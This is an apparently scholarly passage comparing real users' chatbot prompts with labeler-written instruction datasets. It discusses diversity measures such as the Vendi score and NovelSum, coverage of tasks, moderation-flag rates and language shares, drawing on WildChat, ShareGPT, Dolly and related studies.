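Pasted text is difficult to count because WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M store each message as a single block, without recording which part the user typed. Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, searched opening messages in both logs for ones that combine a user's own request with text that appears to come from elsewhere. They found 20,348 likely cases. Two people independently checked a random sample of 100 and confirmed 94 and 93, respectively.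 The search shows that users write such messages for many kinds of task, but it does not establish their share of all messages.

Even recent models have trouble when nothing marks where pasted text ends and the user's own comment begins. Panthi and colleagues built 300 editing tasks in which a casual comment follows the pasted text on the next line. All 20 models they tested sometimes worked the comment into the edited text, at rates from 7.7% to 66.7%. In one case, the comment was "I barely slept last night," and the model added a remark about a sleepless night to the technical question it was editing. Guidelines that ask for a clear instruction would discourage labelers from writing prompts with this kind of ambiguity.

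### What happens after the first message

The largest difference in form may lie in what follows the opening prompt. Jin and colleagues had GPT-4o sort WildChat's user messages by their relation to the opening request:

| Type of message | Share of user messages |
|---|---|
| Opening request | 27.07% |
| New request | 40.40% |
| Another attempt at the same task, with feedback | 26.51% |
| Another attempt, without feedback | 4.77% |
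| Praise or satisfaction | 1.25% |

After the fifth turn, attempts with feedback made up 83.15% of user messages. These averaged 272 characters, compared with 725 for opening requests, because the user could rely on what was already in the conversation.

The 83% is better understood as the share of late messages that continue or revise the original task than as a rate of complaints. The category includes any revised version of the task and any implicit feedback. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks what wearing a hood means in a fictional world, then how different social classes there see it. The second question counts as another attempt with feedback, though nothing suggests that the user disliked the first answer. Conversations that reach a sixth turn are also not typical, because satisfied users tend to leave before then.

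*Signals, Evidence, and Context* uses a narrower scheme that sorts replies to checkable claims and recommendations by whether the user accepts the answer, asks for support, or disputes it.

Some follow-ups are corrections. One user asked for a 2000-word essay, received a shorter one, and replied "i said 2000 + word". The first request had no plus sign, so the reply repeats the length requirement but also suggests that 2000 words was a minimum. Labelers can write follow-ups too, as OpenAssistant's volunteers did, but they didn't need the answer, so they have to imagine being dissatisfied with it.

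### The same need in two forms

A labeler inventing a request from a tenant whose heating has stopped working might write, "Write a friendly email of under 100 words to my landlord. Explain that the heating has not worked for six days, and ask when someone will come to repair it."

A real tenant might type "email landlord heating broken". The model returns a formal letter with gaps for names and dates. The tenant answers, "too formal hes nice. and shorter". The second version is friendlier but asks for a repair at the landlord's earliest convenience, so the tenant writes, "no its been 6 days, need to know WHEN someones coming". The third version is roughly the email the labeler's prompt would have produced on the first try.

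The labeler's prompt can teach a model to meet several stated conditions at once. The response is easy to check by counting the words and looking for the six days. Longer lists of conditions are harder to follow, and *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) found that putting every requirement into one prompt reduced performance. But this kind of prompt gives the model no practice in deciding what to do when a prompt doesn't state its conditions.

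The tenant's opening makes the model choose whether to guess, state its guess, or ask a question. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) observed all three behaviours in AI agents that search for information and write reports, and found that leaving out even one key detail often made the answer cover less of what the user needed. But *What Prompts Don't Say* found that models often get unstated requirements right, though not consistently. The two corrections then give the model practice in revising. In the third version, it has to add the six days while keeping the friendly tone, even though the tenant's last message doesn't mention tone.

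However, ordinary supervised fine-tuning makes poor use of the corrections. The loss covers all three replies, so the model is also trained to produce the formal letter that the tenant rejected. Jin and colleagues instead have a model rewrite the rejected reply in light of the user's next message, and then train the model to prefer the rewrite to the original. In the example, the model would be trained to answer "email landlord heating broken" with a short, friendly email.

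This teaches the model a default way to answer vague requests, which may not suit a particular user, such as a tenant whose landlord has ignored three letters. Jin and colleagues also give the model a summary of each user's preferences, drawn from earlier conversations, so that it can adapt to the person.

Facts need different treatment from tone. Rewriting the first reply to mention the six days would train the model to state a fact that wasn't in the prompt. It would be better to teach the model to leave a blank for that detail or ask for it.

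## Which kind of prompt is more diverse, and how is that measured?

Most published comparisons find users' prompts more diverse than labelers', but these comparisons have weaknesses. Large logs of user prompts also contain a lot of repetition, so the answer depends partly on how a measure treats duplicates.

"Diversity" covers several properties that can change independently. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, borrow three from outside language research. *Variety* is the number of categories in a dataset, *balance* is how evenly items are spread across them, and *disparity* is how different the categories are from each other. A dataset with 9,000 requests for essays and 1,000 for code has low variety and poor balance. Replacing the code requests with requests for poems would lower its disparity, since poems are more like essays than code is.

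### Counting words

The simplest measures compare wording. *Distinct-n* is the number of different n-grams (sequences of n words) in a dataset, divided by the total number of n-grams. A *verb-noun count* uses a grammar parser to find each prompt's main verb and its object, such as "write" and "email", and counts the different pairs. Self-Instruct uses this count to describe its model-written prompts.

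Both measures can rise when the same request is worded differently. The tenant's "email landlord heating broken" shares no two-word sequence with the labeler's version of the same request, so distinct-2 counts no overlap between them. A verb-noun count may leave out the tenant's message, because "email" could be read as a noun, which would leave the message without a main verb. Distinct-n also tends to fall as a dataset grows and common phrases recur, so it is only comparable between datasets of the same size.

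The *type-token ratio*, the number of distinct words in a text divided by the total number of words, can fail to measure a dataset's diversity. Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, computed it for each training example and averaged the results over datasets of 10,000 examples. A single example copied 10,000 times scored 0.887, higher than any real dataset in the study, because the average captures repetition only within each example.

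### Distances between prompts

Newer measures use *embeddings*. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Subtracting it from 1 gives the cosine distance, and the *mean pairwise distance* averages this over all pairs of prompts:

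$$\bar d = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \big(1 - \cos(e_i, e_j)\big)$$

Here $e_i$ is the embedding of prompt $i$ and $n$ is the number of prompts.

*The Vendi Score* (2022) takes a different approach, borrowed from ecology, where a common measure of diversity is the exponential of the entropy of the species in a habitat. Prompts don't come sorted into species, so the method starts from a matrix $K$ whose entry $K_{ij}$ is the similarity of prompts $i$ and $j$, with 1 for a prompt compared with itself. If $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$, which add up to 1, the score is

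$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big).$$

The result is an effective number of different prompts, between 1 and $n$.

If four prompts are completely unlike each other, all six pairs are at distance 1, so the mean distance is 1. $K$ has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so each eigenvalue of $K/4$ is 1/4, the entropy is $\ln 4$, and the Vendi score is 4. If the set instead contains two completely different prompts, each appearing twice, two of the six pairs are at distance 0, and the mean distance falls to 4/6, or 0.67. The eigenvalues become 1/2, 1/2, 0 and 0, so the Vendi score is 2, the number of different prompts.

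The mean distance gets worse at detecting copies as datasets grow. If a dataset consists of 100 completely different prompts copied 100 times each, only about 1% of its pairs are identical, so its mean distance is 0.99, but its Vendi score is 100 out of a possible 10,000. In real data, Yang and colleagues found the same mean distance, 0.634, for 10,000 examples drawn at random from a pool and for 100 examples from that pool copied 100 times each.

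They designed their own measure, *NovelSum*, to avoid this. It adds up a "novelty" value for every example in the dataset:

$$v(x_i) = \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{1}{\mathrm{rank}_i(j)} \; \sigma(x_j)^{0.5} \; d(x_i, x_j)$$

The distance $d$ to the nearest other example gets full weight, the distance to the second nearest gets half, and so on, so a close copy lowers the value a lot. The density factor $\sigma$ is larger where examples in a reference pool are crowded. Yang and colleagues included it because two maths or coding problems can have similar embeddings and still teach different things.

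The table applies the three measures to four prompts. To keep the arithmetic simple, it leaves out NovelSum's density factor and rescales the result so that the maximum is 1.

| The four prompts | Mean distance | Vendi score | NovelSum, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| All unlike | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Two prompts, each appearing twice | 0.67 | 2 | 0.45 |
| One prompt three times, another once | 0.50 | 1.75 | 0.39 |
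| One prompt four times | 0 | 1 | 0 |

All of these measures depend on the embedding model. Yang and colleagues got a mean distance of 0.656 for a sample of ShareGPT using embeddings from LLaMA-3-8B, and 0.285 for ShareGPT using embeddings from Qwen-2.5-7B. Mean distances from different papers therefore can't be compared unless the papers used the same embedding model.

Su and colleagues tested 21 embedding-based measures by building series of datasets in which only variety, balance or disparity changed, and checking whether each measure ranked the datasets correctly. Mean pairwise distance did about half as well on Wikipedia sentences as on simulated data, and they recommend against using it. Graph entropy did best overall, and they suggest the Vendi score as the next choice. They tested single sentences, so the ranking of measures might differ for long prompts with pasted text.

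Some published Vendi scores are useful for ranking datasets but are not effective counts of distinct examples. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) generalises the score to a family of versions that weight common and rare items differently. Yang and colleagues used a version that is more sensitive to rare items and reported values in the millions for datasets of 10,000 examples. Their table gives 10,800 for one example copied 10,000 times, which should score 1.

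### Counting intentions

Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *#InsTag*, had ChatGPT label each request with *tags* for what the user wanted, such as "information retrieval" or "for loop". It produced more than 100,000 different tags, which they reduced to 6,587 by dropping those that occurred fewer than 20 times and merging near-synonyms. They defined a dataset's diversity as the share of these tags that occur in it, and its complexity as the average number of tags per request.

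Tags are easier to interpret than distances between vectors, and copying a prompt doesn't raise the score. However, the score ignores balance, because a tag counts the same whether it occurs once or ten thousand times. The score also tends to rise with the size of the dataset, since a larger dataset has more chances to include each tag. And the cut-off at 20 removes the rarest requests, which may be where real user prompts differ most from the ones contractors think of.

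Lu and colleagues found that ShareGPT contained a large share of the tags in the other datasets they examined. Three large sets of model-written prompts did too, so this kind of breadth isn't unique to users' prompts. OpenChat's training set is better evidence that users' prompts are diverse, because it had high tag diversity with only about 8,000 conversations, filtered from ShareGPT.

### Comparing users' prompts with labelers'

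In 2025 Jin and colleagues took 500 conversation contexts from each of three datasets, embedded them with the same OpenAI model, and computed the mean pairwise distances:

| Dataset | Who wrote the prompts | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Users of a free ChatGPT service | 0.865 |
| HelpSteer2 | Mostly ChatGPT users, through ShareGPT | 0.848 |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers chatting with a model | 0.751 |

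They concluded that real interactions are more diverse than existing preference datasets, in which annotators rate or rank responses. But only one of the two datasets they compared with WildChat has labeler-written prompts. *HelpSteer2* (2024) took over 95% of its prompts from ShareGPT. Its creators sorted similar prompts into about 1,000 topics to get a diverse sample, and added some of their own for business tasks such as summarisation. The difference of 0.017 between WildChat and HelpSteer2 is therefore between two sets of mostly organic prompts. It is also small enough that another sample of 500 might reverse it.

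The comparison with HH-RLHF is more relevant because its crowdworkers wrote the user's side of each conversation. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that roughly 20 of them produced about 80% of the data. The gap of about 0.1 between HH-RLHF and WildChat is probably too large to be chance, but it could come from having so few writers as much as from paying them. Prompts from thousands of paid writers might score closer to WildChat.

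A comparison of ShareGPT with Dolly, which Databricks employees wrote, gives a more mixed picture. Yang and colleagues drew 10,000 examples from each, so size doesn't affect the result:

| Measure and embedding model | ShareGPT | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| Mean distance, LLaMA | 0.656 | 0.603 |
| Mean distance, Qwen | 0.285 | 0.221 |
| NovelSum, LLaMA | 0.628 | 0.500 |
| NovelSum, Qwen | 0.392 | 0.320 |
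| Distance to nearest neighbour, LLaMA | 0.574 | 0.596 |
| Distance to nearest neighbour, Qwen | 0.289 | 0.293 |

ShareGPT covers a wider area, but a typical Dolly example is slightly further from its nearest neighbour. The Databricks employees who wrote Dolly apparently produced fewer near-copies of one another's prompts, though within a narrower range. Yang and colleagues mention only ShareGPT's wider coverage, which they attribute to the wider range of people who contributed to it.

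Drawing samples of equal size also hides some of ShareGPT's repetition. The ShareGPT copy had about 103,000 examples, so any two near-copies had roughly a 1% chance of both being sampled. For Dolly, with 15,000 examples, the chance was about 44%. ShareGPT's examples still had closer neighbours than Dolly's, and those neighbours would be even closer in the full dataset.

NovelSum is also biased in this comparison because it measures density against a reference pool that included ShareGPT but not Dolly. An example unlike anything in the pool gets a low density factor, which lowers its dataset's score. Dolly's score may therefore be lower because its examples differ from ShareGPT's. The mean distance doesn't have this bias and still favours ShareGPT. However, the embeddings represent training examples rather than prompts alone, so the responses may have affected that result.

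### WildChat's coverage test

Zhao and colleagues tried to measure whether one dataset contains the range of another. They tuned a separate copy of Llama-2 7B, an open model from Meta, on the opening prompts of each dataset, and then tested how well each copy predicted the opening prompts of the others. Ordinary instruction tuning masks the prompt, but here the prompt was what the model learned to produce. For a model with weights $\theta_A$, tuned on dataset $A$, the *negative log-likelihood* on dataset $B$ is

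$$\mathrm{NLL}(A \to B) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim B}\big[\log p_{\theta_A}(x)\big].$$

A low value means that a model trained only on $A$ predicts the prompts in $B$ well. Unlike a distance, the measure depends on direction, so a model trained on a broad dataset can predict a narrow one well without the reverse being true.

The model tuned on WildChat predicted OpenAssistant's and ShareGPT's prompts better than any model except the ones tuned on those datasets. It also came close to the best scores on Dolly and Alpaca. Zhao and colleagues present these results in a heat map as evidence that WildChat covers the other datasets.

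However, the paper doesn't report matching the datasets by size. Each model trained on 70% of its own dataset, about 10,500 prompts for Dolly and 36,400 for Alpaca. The version of WildChat in this test covered more than five months of traffic and probably held several hundred thousand conversations. WildChat's user messages are also longer, averaging 296 tokens, compared with 110 for Dolly's and 20 for Alpaca's. A model trained on far more prompt text will usually predict prompts better, even if the extra text isn't more varied.

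Language probably affected the result for OpenAssistant as well. In OpenAssistant, 56% of messages are in English and 10% are in Russian. WildChat is similar, with 53% in English and 12% in Russian, while Dolly and Alpaca are entirely in English. Covering several languages is a form of diversity, but it is weak evidence that WildChat contains a wider range of requests.

In a second test, Zhao and colleagues used equal samples of 10,000 opening prompts from each dataset. They embedded the prompts and plotted them with t-SNE, which reduces vectors to two dimensions while trying to keep neighbours together. WildChat's points overlapped almost completely with those of the other datasets and also filled additional areas. This supports their conclusion, but t-SNE distorts distances and areas, so the plot can't show how much wider WildChat's range is. Repeating the coverage test with the same number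 of English tokens from every dataset would measure that better.

### Templates and copies in user logs

Many users don't write their own prompts. Zhang and colleagues analyzed prompt collections and found that the most frequent five-word sequences in ShareGPT include "please write in English language" and "write a comprehensive reply to". These look like parts of templates that people pasted and filled in. OpenAssistant's volunteers also used stock phrasing, since "you to act as", a standard opening for role-play prompts, was among the frequent phrases in that dataset.

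Copying is easiest to see with *jailbreaks*, prompts meant to make a model ignore its restrictions, because people share them online. Zhao and colleagues counted exact copies of seven well-known jailbreaks in WildChat. The most common appeared 3,903 times, from 211 users. That is more than ten times as many people as wrote most of HH-RLHF, but their copies added no more variety than a single copy would have.

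The seven jailbreaks appeared 9,845 times in total, a little under 1% of the number of conversations in WildChat. The log contains more copying than this, since the count leaves out ordinary templates and the bulk submissions that scripts may have sent to sites like LMSYS's. Jin and colleagues removed requests related to Midjourney, an image generator, before building the dataset they sampled, so their 0.865 comes from a log that had already been cleaned. Developers who train on user traffic usually remove copies too.

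Diversity measures can give very different results for a log with one dominant template. Suppose half of 10,000 prompts are copies of the same text and the other 5,000 are completely unlike each other. The log contains 5,001 different prompts. The mean distance between prompts is about 0.75, which doesn't look alarming. But the Vendi score is only $\sqrt{2 \times 10{,}000}$, or about 141, because it penalises poor balance heavily. Whether this log is closer to 5,001 useful prompts or to 141 depends on what a model learns from a skewed dataset.

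### How many instructions a model needs

Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, studied that question with a fully controlled artificial task. Each instruction is a rule for replacing one string of letters with another, and the model has to apply it to the first match in a given text. For example, the rule "iss → art" turns "mississippi" into "martissippi". The researchers trained small models from scratch on a million examples each, varying the number of different rules in those examples, and tested the models on rules that were not in the training data.

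Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never learned to apply new ones, even with thousands of examples of each rule, while models trained on 1,000 or more always did, even with only a handful of examples of each. So for a fixed amount of data, it worked far better to have more instructions with fewer examples of each.

Next, the researchers made some rules much more common than others, as happens in real traffic. With 1,000 rules, accuracy fell steeply once the distribution became too uneven, because many rules hardly appeared. With 10,000 or 100,000 rules, the imbalance did little harm. If prompts behave similarly, the log with one dominant template is closer to having 5,001 useful prompts than 141. A large, repetitive log could then still teach a model a lot because it contains the rare requests, although training on the copies wastes computation.

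A large number of rules didn't help if the rules were alike. The researchers trained models only on rules with a restricted pattern, such as repeated letters ("aaabbbccc") or repeated groups ("abcabc"). These models handled new rules of the same type but scored zero on less restricted ones. Combining those two patterns didn't help, but adding a third, mirrored pattern did, provided there were enough rules. This is a reason to worry about having contractors write thousands of prompts in a few assigned categories, though three letter patterns are a very loose analogy for categories of work.

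The thresholds of 300 and 1,000 don't carry over to real prompts, because these models started with no knowledge of language, while a pretrained model has already seen many kinds of request in its training text. But Zhang, Wang and Charton found the same general trend when they tuned Llama-2 7B on a harder version of the task, in which the model also had to encrypt the replacement word.

### Does diversity improve a model trained on real requests?

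*Only-IF* (2024), by the same researchers, tested variety with real training data. A coding model tuned on 20,000 programming examples averaged 64.2 on four coding benchmarks. Replacing 2,000 of those examples with general requests from Alpaca raised the average to 67.1, higher than the 66.4 from 75,000 programming examples. Replacing 5,000 lowered it to 64.5, so variety helped only up to a point. Of the eight mixtures with 75,000 examples, seven did better than programming examples alone and one did slightly worse.

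The gains were larger for a general-purpose model trained on 20,000 maths, coding and reasoning problems. When the researchers replaced half of these with examples from OpenOrca, a broader collection, the model's overall average rose from 39.1 to 44.9. Most of the improvement was in following instructions, a kind of request the original data lacked, where the score rose from 25.3 to 43.9. Without that category, the average rose only from 47.3 to 49.0.

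To control more closely for other differences, Lu and colleagues drew sets of 6,000 examples from one pool, kept the average number of tags per request at about 5, and varied only the share of tags covered. Scores on MT-Bench, a set of conversations graded by GPT-4, rose with coverage but seemed to plateau between 50% and 90%. A random sample of 6,000 fell within that range, covering 71.9% of the tags. This suggests that a moderate increase in diversity may make little difference for a dataset that is already broad.

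Yang and colleagues report a much stronger relationship. They tuned LLaMA-3-8B on 53 datasets and compared each dataset's diversity with the resulting model's combined score on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, another benchmark graded by GPT-4. They repeated the test with Qwen-2.5-7B on 25 datasets. The table gives the correlations, each an average of two standard coefficients:

| Measure | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
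|---|---|---|
| NovelSum | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Cluster inertia (spread around cluster centres) | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Vendi score (their version) | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Mean cosine distance | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Distance to nearest neighbour | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Type-token ratio | −0.27 | −0.30 |

The 0.97 correlation is less impressive than it looks, because nearly half of the LLaMA datasets consisted of copied examples, including sets with a single example repeated 10,000 times. A measure can get a high correlation largely by giving such datasets low scores, which doesn't help anyone choose between two ordinary collections. The correlation also depends on NovelSum's settings, and it dropped to 0.81 when the weights fell off faster with rank. Su and colleagues object more generally that a measure may correlate with performance because it picks up something other than diversity, though NovelSum is not among the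 21 measures in their benchmark.

The responses could be one such factor. On Qwen, training on 10,000 examples from Dolly produced a model that scored −0.49 on the combined scale, where 0 is roughly average. Training on just 100 examples from the pool of chatbot conversations, copied 100 times each, produced a score of −0.43. On LLaMA, Dolly did much better than the copies. Still, the Qwen result is hard to explain by the variety of prompts. It is easier to explain if GPT-4 rated the style of a chatbot's answers higher than that of answers written by Databricks employees.

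Yang and colleagues have better evidence from using NovelSum to choose training data. All the candidates came from the same pool, so the responses came from the same sources. Over three runs, a LLaMA model trained on 10,000 examples chosen to maximise NovelSum scored 6.47 on MT-Bench and 78.1 on AlpacaEval, compared with 6.18 and 75.5 for random selection. But a different method, which skipped any example too similar to one already chosen, did worse than random selection on LLaMA, even though it raised the mean distance, the nearest-neighbour distance and the Vendi score.

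None of these experiments compares labelers' prompts with users' while holding the responses fixed. Jin and colleagues come closest, reporting that their method for training on WildChat conversations benefited from more diverse interactions, but they didn't train on an equally diverse set of labeler-written prompts. The evidence supports collecting the kinds of requests that a dataset lacks, and users are a good source of those. It doesn't show that a difference like that between 0.865 and 0.751 would make a model noticeably better.

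## Which tasks does each kind leave out?

Labelers tend to leave out tasks that aren't on their list of categories, and subjects they wouldn't raise at work. Users leave out problems they don't have, including many of the difficult or exactly specified ones that developers want models to handle. Estimating either gap requires knowing what people ask for in general, and the public logs are a biased sample of those requests.

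### Category lists and actual requests

Databricks gave its employees eight categories: creative writing, brainstorming, summarising, extracting information, classifying, and three kinds of question answering. No Robots has ten, including rewriting, chat and coding, which Databricks' list lacks. Neither list has a heading for advice, planning or translation. A missing heading doesn't rule a task out, since an employee could still have written "How do I tell my sister I can't come to her wedding?" as a general question. But someone thinking up a general question may well think of trivia first.

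Coding is the clearest omission from labeler-written prompts. Dolly has no category for it, and it makes up only 3.5% of No Robots, compared with about a fifth of ShareGPT. Zheng and colleagues sorted the prompts from 100,000 English conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M into 20 topics, five of which were about code and software.

The figure for ShareGPT comes from *The Shifted and The Overlooked* (Ouyang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which compared users' requests with the datasets that language researchers had built. GPT-4 labelled 94,145 ShareGPT samples by naming the subject, summarising the request in a sentence, and then describing the type of task in its own words. The researchers merged the resulting 13,783 task types using rules, embeddings and manual checks, so that "recipe suggestions" and "cooking tips" were grouped together. Three graduate students reviewed 100 of the labels and found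 none that were outright wrong.

Help with writing made up 21.3% of the samples and coding 19.9%. The researchers then picked out six less common tasks that they considered neglected:

| Task | Share of ShareGPT samples | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | 7.3% | How Robert Frost uses metaphor in a poem |
| Evaluation | 4% | Scoring a résumé out of 100 |
| Discussion | 3.8% | Whether to help local or overseas charities |
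| Advice | 3% | What to do about a father who threatens to throw the user out |
| Planning | 2.7% | A drive from London to Nice with charging stops for an electric car |
| Design | 2.5% | Logo ideas for a start-up |

They compared these with 2,911 English text datasets from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. More than two thirds of the datasets were for question answering or text classification, and over 80% took their text from Wikipedia or the news.

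The abstract calls design and planning "prevalent" among users, which overstates shares of 2.5% and 2.7%. All six tasks together come to about 23%, so the neglected part of ShareGPT is substantial, but no single task in it is common. The comparison also sets shares of requests, labelled by GPT-4, against shares of datasets, labelled by their metadata. Questions about personal problems would count as advice among the requests but as question answering among the datasets. The 94,145 samples come from about 51,000 conversations, and long conversations count several times because they had been split.

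More importantly for labelers' prompts, the 2,911 datasets are mostly academic material of the kind used in FLAN. Dolly and No Robots are closer to users' prompts because their categories came from InstructGPT's customers. Labelling Dolly with the same procedure would show how much closer it is, but Ouyang, Wang and colleagues didn't include it.

A list of task categories can include a task by name and still miss most of what users mean by it, because the same word can cover different work in research and in use. "Analysis" in an academic dataset often means choosing a label, such as one of 25 types of risk in a financial report. ShareGPT users who asked for an analysis usually didn't specify which aspects they wanted. Academic planning benchmarks had models work out how to stack blocks, while users wanted itineraries and courses of study.

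### Subjects labelers avoid

Zhao and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation tool, a classifier that flags sexual, hateful, violent and similar text, over six datasets. They also measured the languages in four of them. The table leaves out Alpaca, whose prompts a model wrote:

| Dataset | Who wrote the prompts | User turns flagged | English | Chinese | Russian | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
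| Dolly | Employees | 0.00% | All | – | – | – |
| OpenAssistant | Volunteers | 0.53% | 56.0% | 4.1% | 10.3% | 17.6% |
| ShareGPT | Users who published a chat | 0.16% | 92.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Visitors to a model-comparison site | 3.08% | 78.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| WildChat | Users of a free ChatGPT service | 6.05% | 52.9% | 13.4% | 11.6% | 2.7% |

Dolly has only about 15,000 prompts, so a rate that rounds to 0.00% means the tool flagged none of them. This isn't surprising, since people wrote the prompts for their employer. OpenAI's contractors also wrote almost nothing sensitive when they made up tasks.

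However, payment can't be the whole explanation, because ShareGPT's users have a lower rate than OpenAssistant's volunteers. How exposed writers feel may matter just as much. ShareGPT's users chose which chats others would read, whereas WildChat's visitors didn't need an account, and the researchers removed names and other personal details from the chats.

The rates also depend on the tool. Detoxify, another classifier, flagged 8.12% of WildChat's user turns, and only 3.73% were flagged by both tools. Zhao and colleagues checked messages that only one tool had flagged and found that most were toxic, so the true rate is probably closer to the 10.46% that at least one tool flagged.

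About 88.5% of what the moderation tool flagged in WildChat was sexual, so the contrast with Dolly is largely about erotica. The tool isn't built to detect questions about debt, embarrassing symptoms or failing marriages, so the table can't show whether labelers avoid those too.

What users ask for also depends on which model is answering. According to the counts Zheng and colleagues published for LMSYS-Chat-1M, the tool flagged user messages in 3.2% of conversations with Vicuna-13B, the site's default, 3.5% with Claude 2 and 5.0% with GPT-4, but 22.8% with Vicuna-33B. Vicuna-33B also produced flagged text in 6,721 conversations, nearly as many as the 7,083 with flagged user messages. Claude 2 produced flagged text in 18 conversations, compared with 78 with flagged user messages. Users could pick a model from a menu, so people who wanted this material may have chosen one that would write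 it, though a few persistent users or scripts could also produce such a pattern. Either way, WildChat's 6.05% applies only to its own service in 2023 and 2024.

### Languages

The language columns mostly reflect how each dataset recruited its writers. The share of Spanish in OpenAssistant's volunteer-written messages is more than six times that in WildChat's user messages. About 30% of WildChat users' IP addresses were in Russia, mainland China or Hong Kong, where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT. WildChat's free page, which passed messages to OpenAI's models, was probably especially attractive there.

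ShareGPT's 92% English share probably reflects filtering rather than the languages its users wrote in. Zhao and colleagues measured it on a copy with 94,145 conversations. *The Shifted and The Overlooked* used GPT-4 to label a copy with the same number of conversations, and describes its data as English only. If the two copies are the same file, someone had already removed most of the non-English text before the measurement, and the remaining 8% consists of text the filtering missed and language-detection errors.

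A big log can hold a lot of text in rare languages. WildChat has about 2.6 million turns, and 14.7% of them are in languages other than its six main ones (the four in the table plus French and German). That averages about 6,250 turns for each of the 62 remaining languages, compared with roughly 3,100 pairs per language in Aya. But the number of turns falls steeply from the more common of these languages to the rarest. A language could make WildChat's list with just over 100 prompts, or about one turn in 26,000, and automatic language detectors are least reliable for languages with little text.

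An organiser who wants prompts in Zulu can look for Zulu speakers, as the Aya project did, though they may find only one. Someone collecting a chatbot's logs has to wait for Zulu speakers to use it, and those speakers may well write in English because the chatbot works better in English.

### Hard, exact and specialist requests

Mathematics made up 6.1% of a sample of WildChat conversations in Zhao and colleagues' count, and about 2% in a later count that used a different classifier. Even 2% of a million conversations is 20,000, so a large log still contains many conversations about mathematics. Neither count measures difficulty, and the later one puts arithmetic and logic puzzles in the same category as advanced work. A log also contains no reference answers, and the users who asked the questions usually didn't know the answers. Someone still has to work out which responses are right, which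 can be a bigger obstacle to training on hard problems than the number of prompts.

Exact format constraints are common in WildChat's long, repeated templates, which researchers tend to discard. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) lists the most frequent of these in WildChat-4.8M, the later release. One, which appears 17,099 times, requires a list of ingredients in the form quantity, unit and description, with "200" instead of "two hundred". Others have the model tag names in financial text or check whether a passage qualifies as a job advertisement.

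Templated prompts come from software that sends the same instructions with new material each time. Removing them makes sense for a study of conversation, and OpenAI likewise left traffic from finished products out of InstructGPT's data. But developers most need an exact format, since a program has to read the output. A log without their requests mostly contains looser constraints, such as one WildChat user's request for a "2000 + word" essay. Still, a model can learn only one format from all 17,099 copies of the ingredients template.

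Specialist work is probably scarce in public logs because specialists have reasons to keep it private. A lawyer, for example, is unlikely to paste a client's contract into a page with a notice that the conversation will be published. In a 2026 pilot, by contrast, Anthropic let three outside groups study private use of Claude without seeing individual conversations. *Enabling independent research* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that one group, from Stanford, found that over half of the conversations involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. People most often brought such work when they wanted professional guidance, particularly on legal and financial questions.

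Developers can pay specialists to write tasks that are missing from user logs. For *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI had professionals with an average of 14 years' experience write 1,320 tasks across 44 occupations, based on work they had done in their jobs, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. These prompts are labeler-written, but their writers had once needed the results, which partly addresses the complaint that paid writers don't care about the answer.

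A good care plan can take many forms, so comparing it with a single correct answer doesn't work. One solution is a *rubric*, a list of criteria, each worth points, that a person or model applies to the response. For *HealthBench* (2025), also from OpenAI, 262 physicians helped produce 48,562 criteria for 5,000 medical conversations. Models wrote many of those conversations, so the physicians spent their limited time largely on defining good answers.

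Both collections show that specialists can write difficult prompts and grade open-ended answers in large numbers. But they are tests, so they do not show how much a model would gain from training on such prompts instead of users' requests.

### Who is in a public log

Zhao and colleagues report that WildChat is 61.9% writing assistance, 13.6% analysis and explanation, 6.7% coding, 6.3% factual information and 6.1% mathematics. These figures come from the opening turns of 1,000 English conversations, sorted by a small classifier trained to imitate GPT-4's labels. The sample size alone gives the 61.9% a margin of error of about three percentage points either way.

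That is far more writing than ChatGPT users ask for. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a working paper by OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard, covers 1.5 million consumer conversations, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. The United Nations University's summary, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, lists practical guidance as the largest use, at about 29%. Writing fell from 36% to 24% over the period studied, while seeking information rose from 14% to 24%. Computer programming accounted for only 4.2% of messages. No Robots' 3.5% for coding looks too low beside ShareGPT but is close to that figure.

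Some of the gap in writing comes from timing, since WildChat's conversations date from April 2023 to April 2024, when writing was probably a larger share of ChatGPT's use as well. WildChat's "assisting or creative writing" category is also broad enough to include requests that OpenAI would count as guidance. Neither difference seems enough to explain a gap between 62% and 24%.

Another part of the explanation is a single template that tells the model to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Hicke and Tomlinson found it 145,547 times in WildChat-4.8M. Unlike the other most frequent templates, it was already in heavy use before September 2024. A classifier would probably label these requests as writing.

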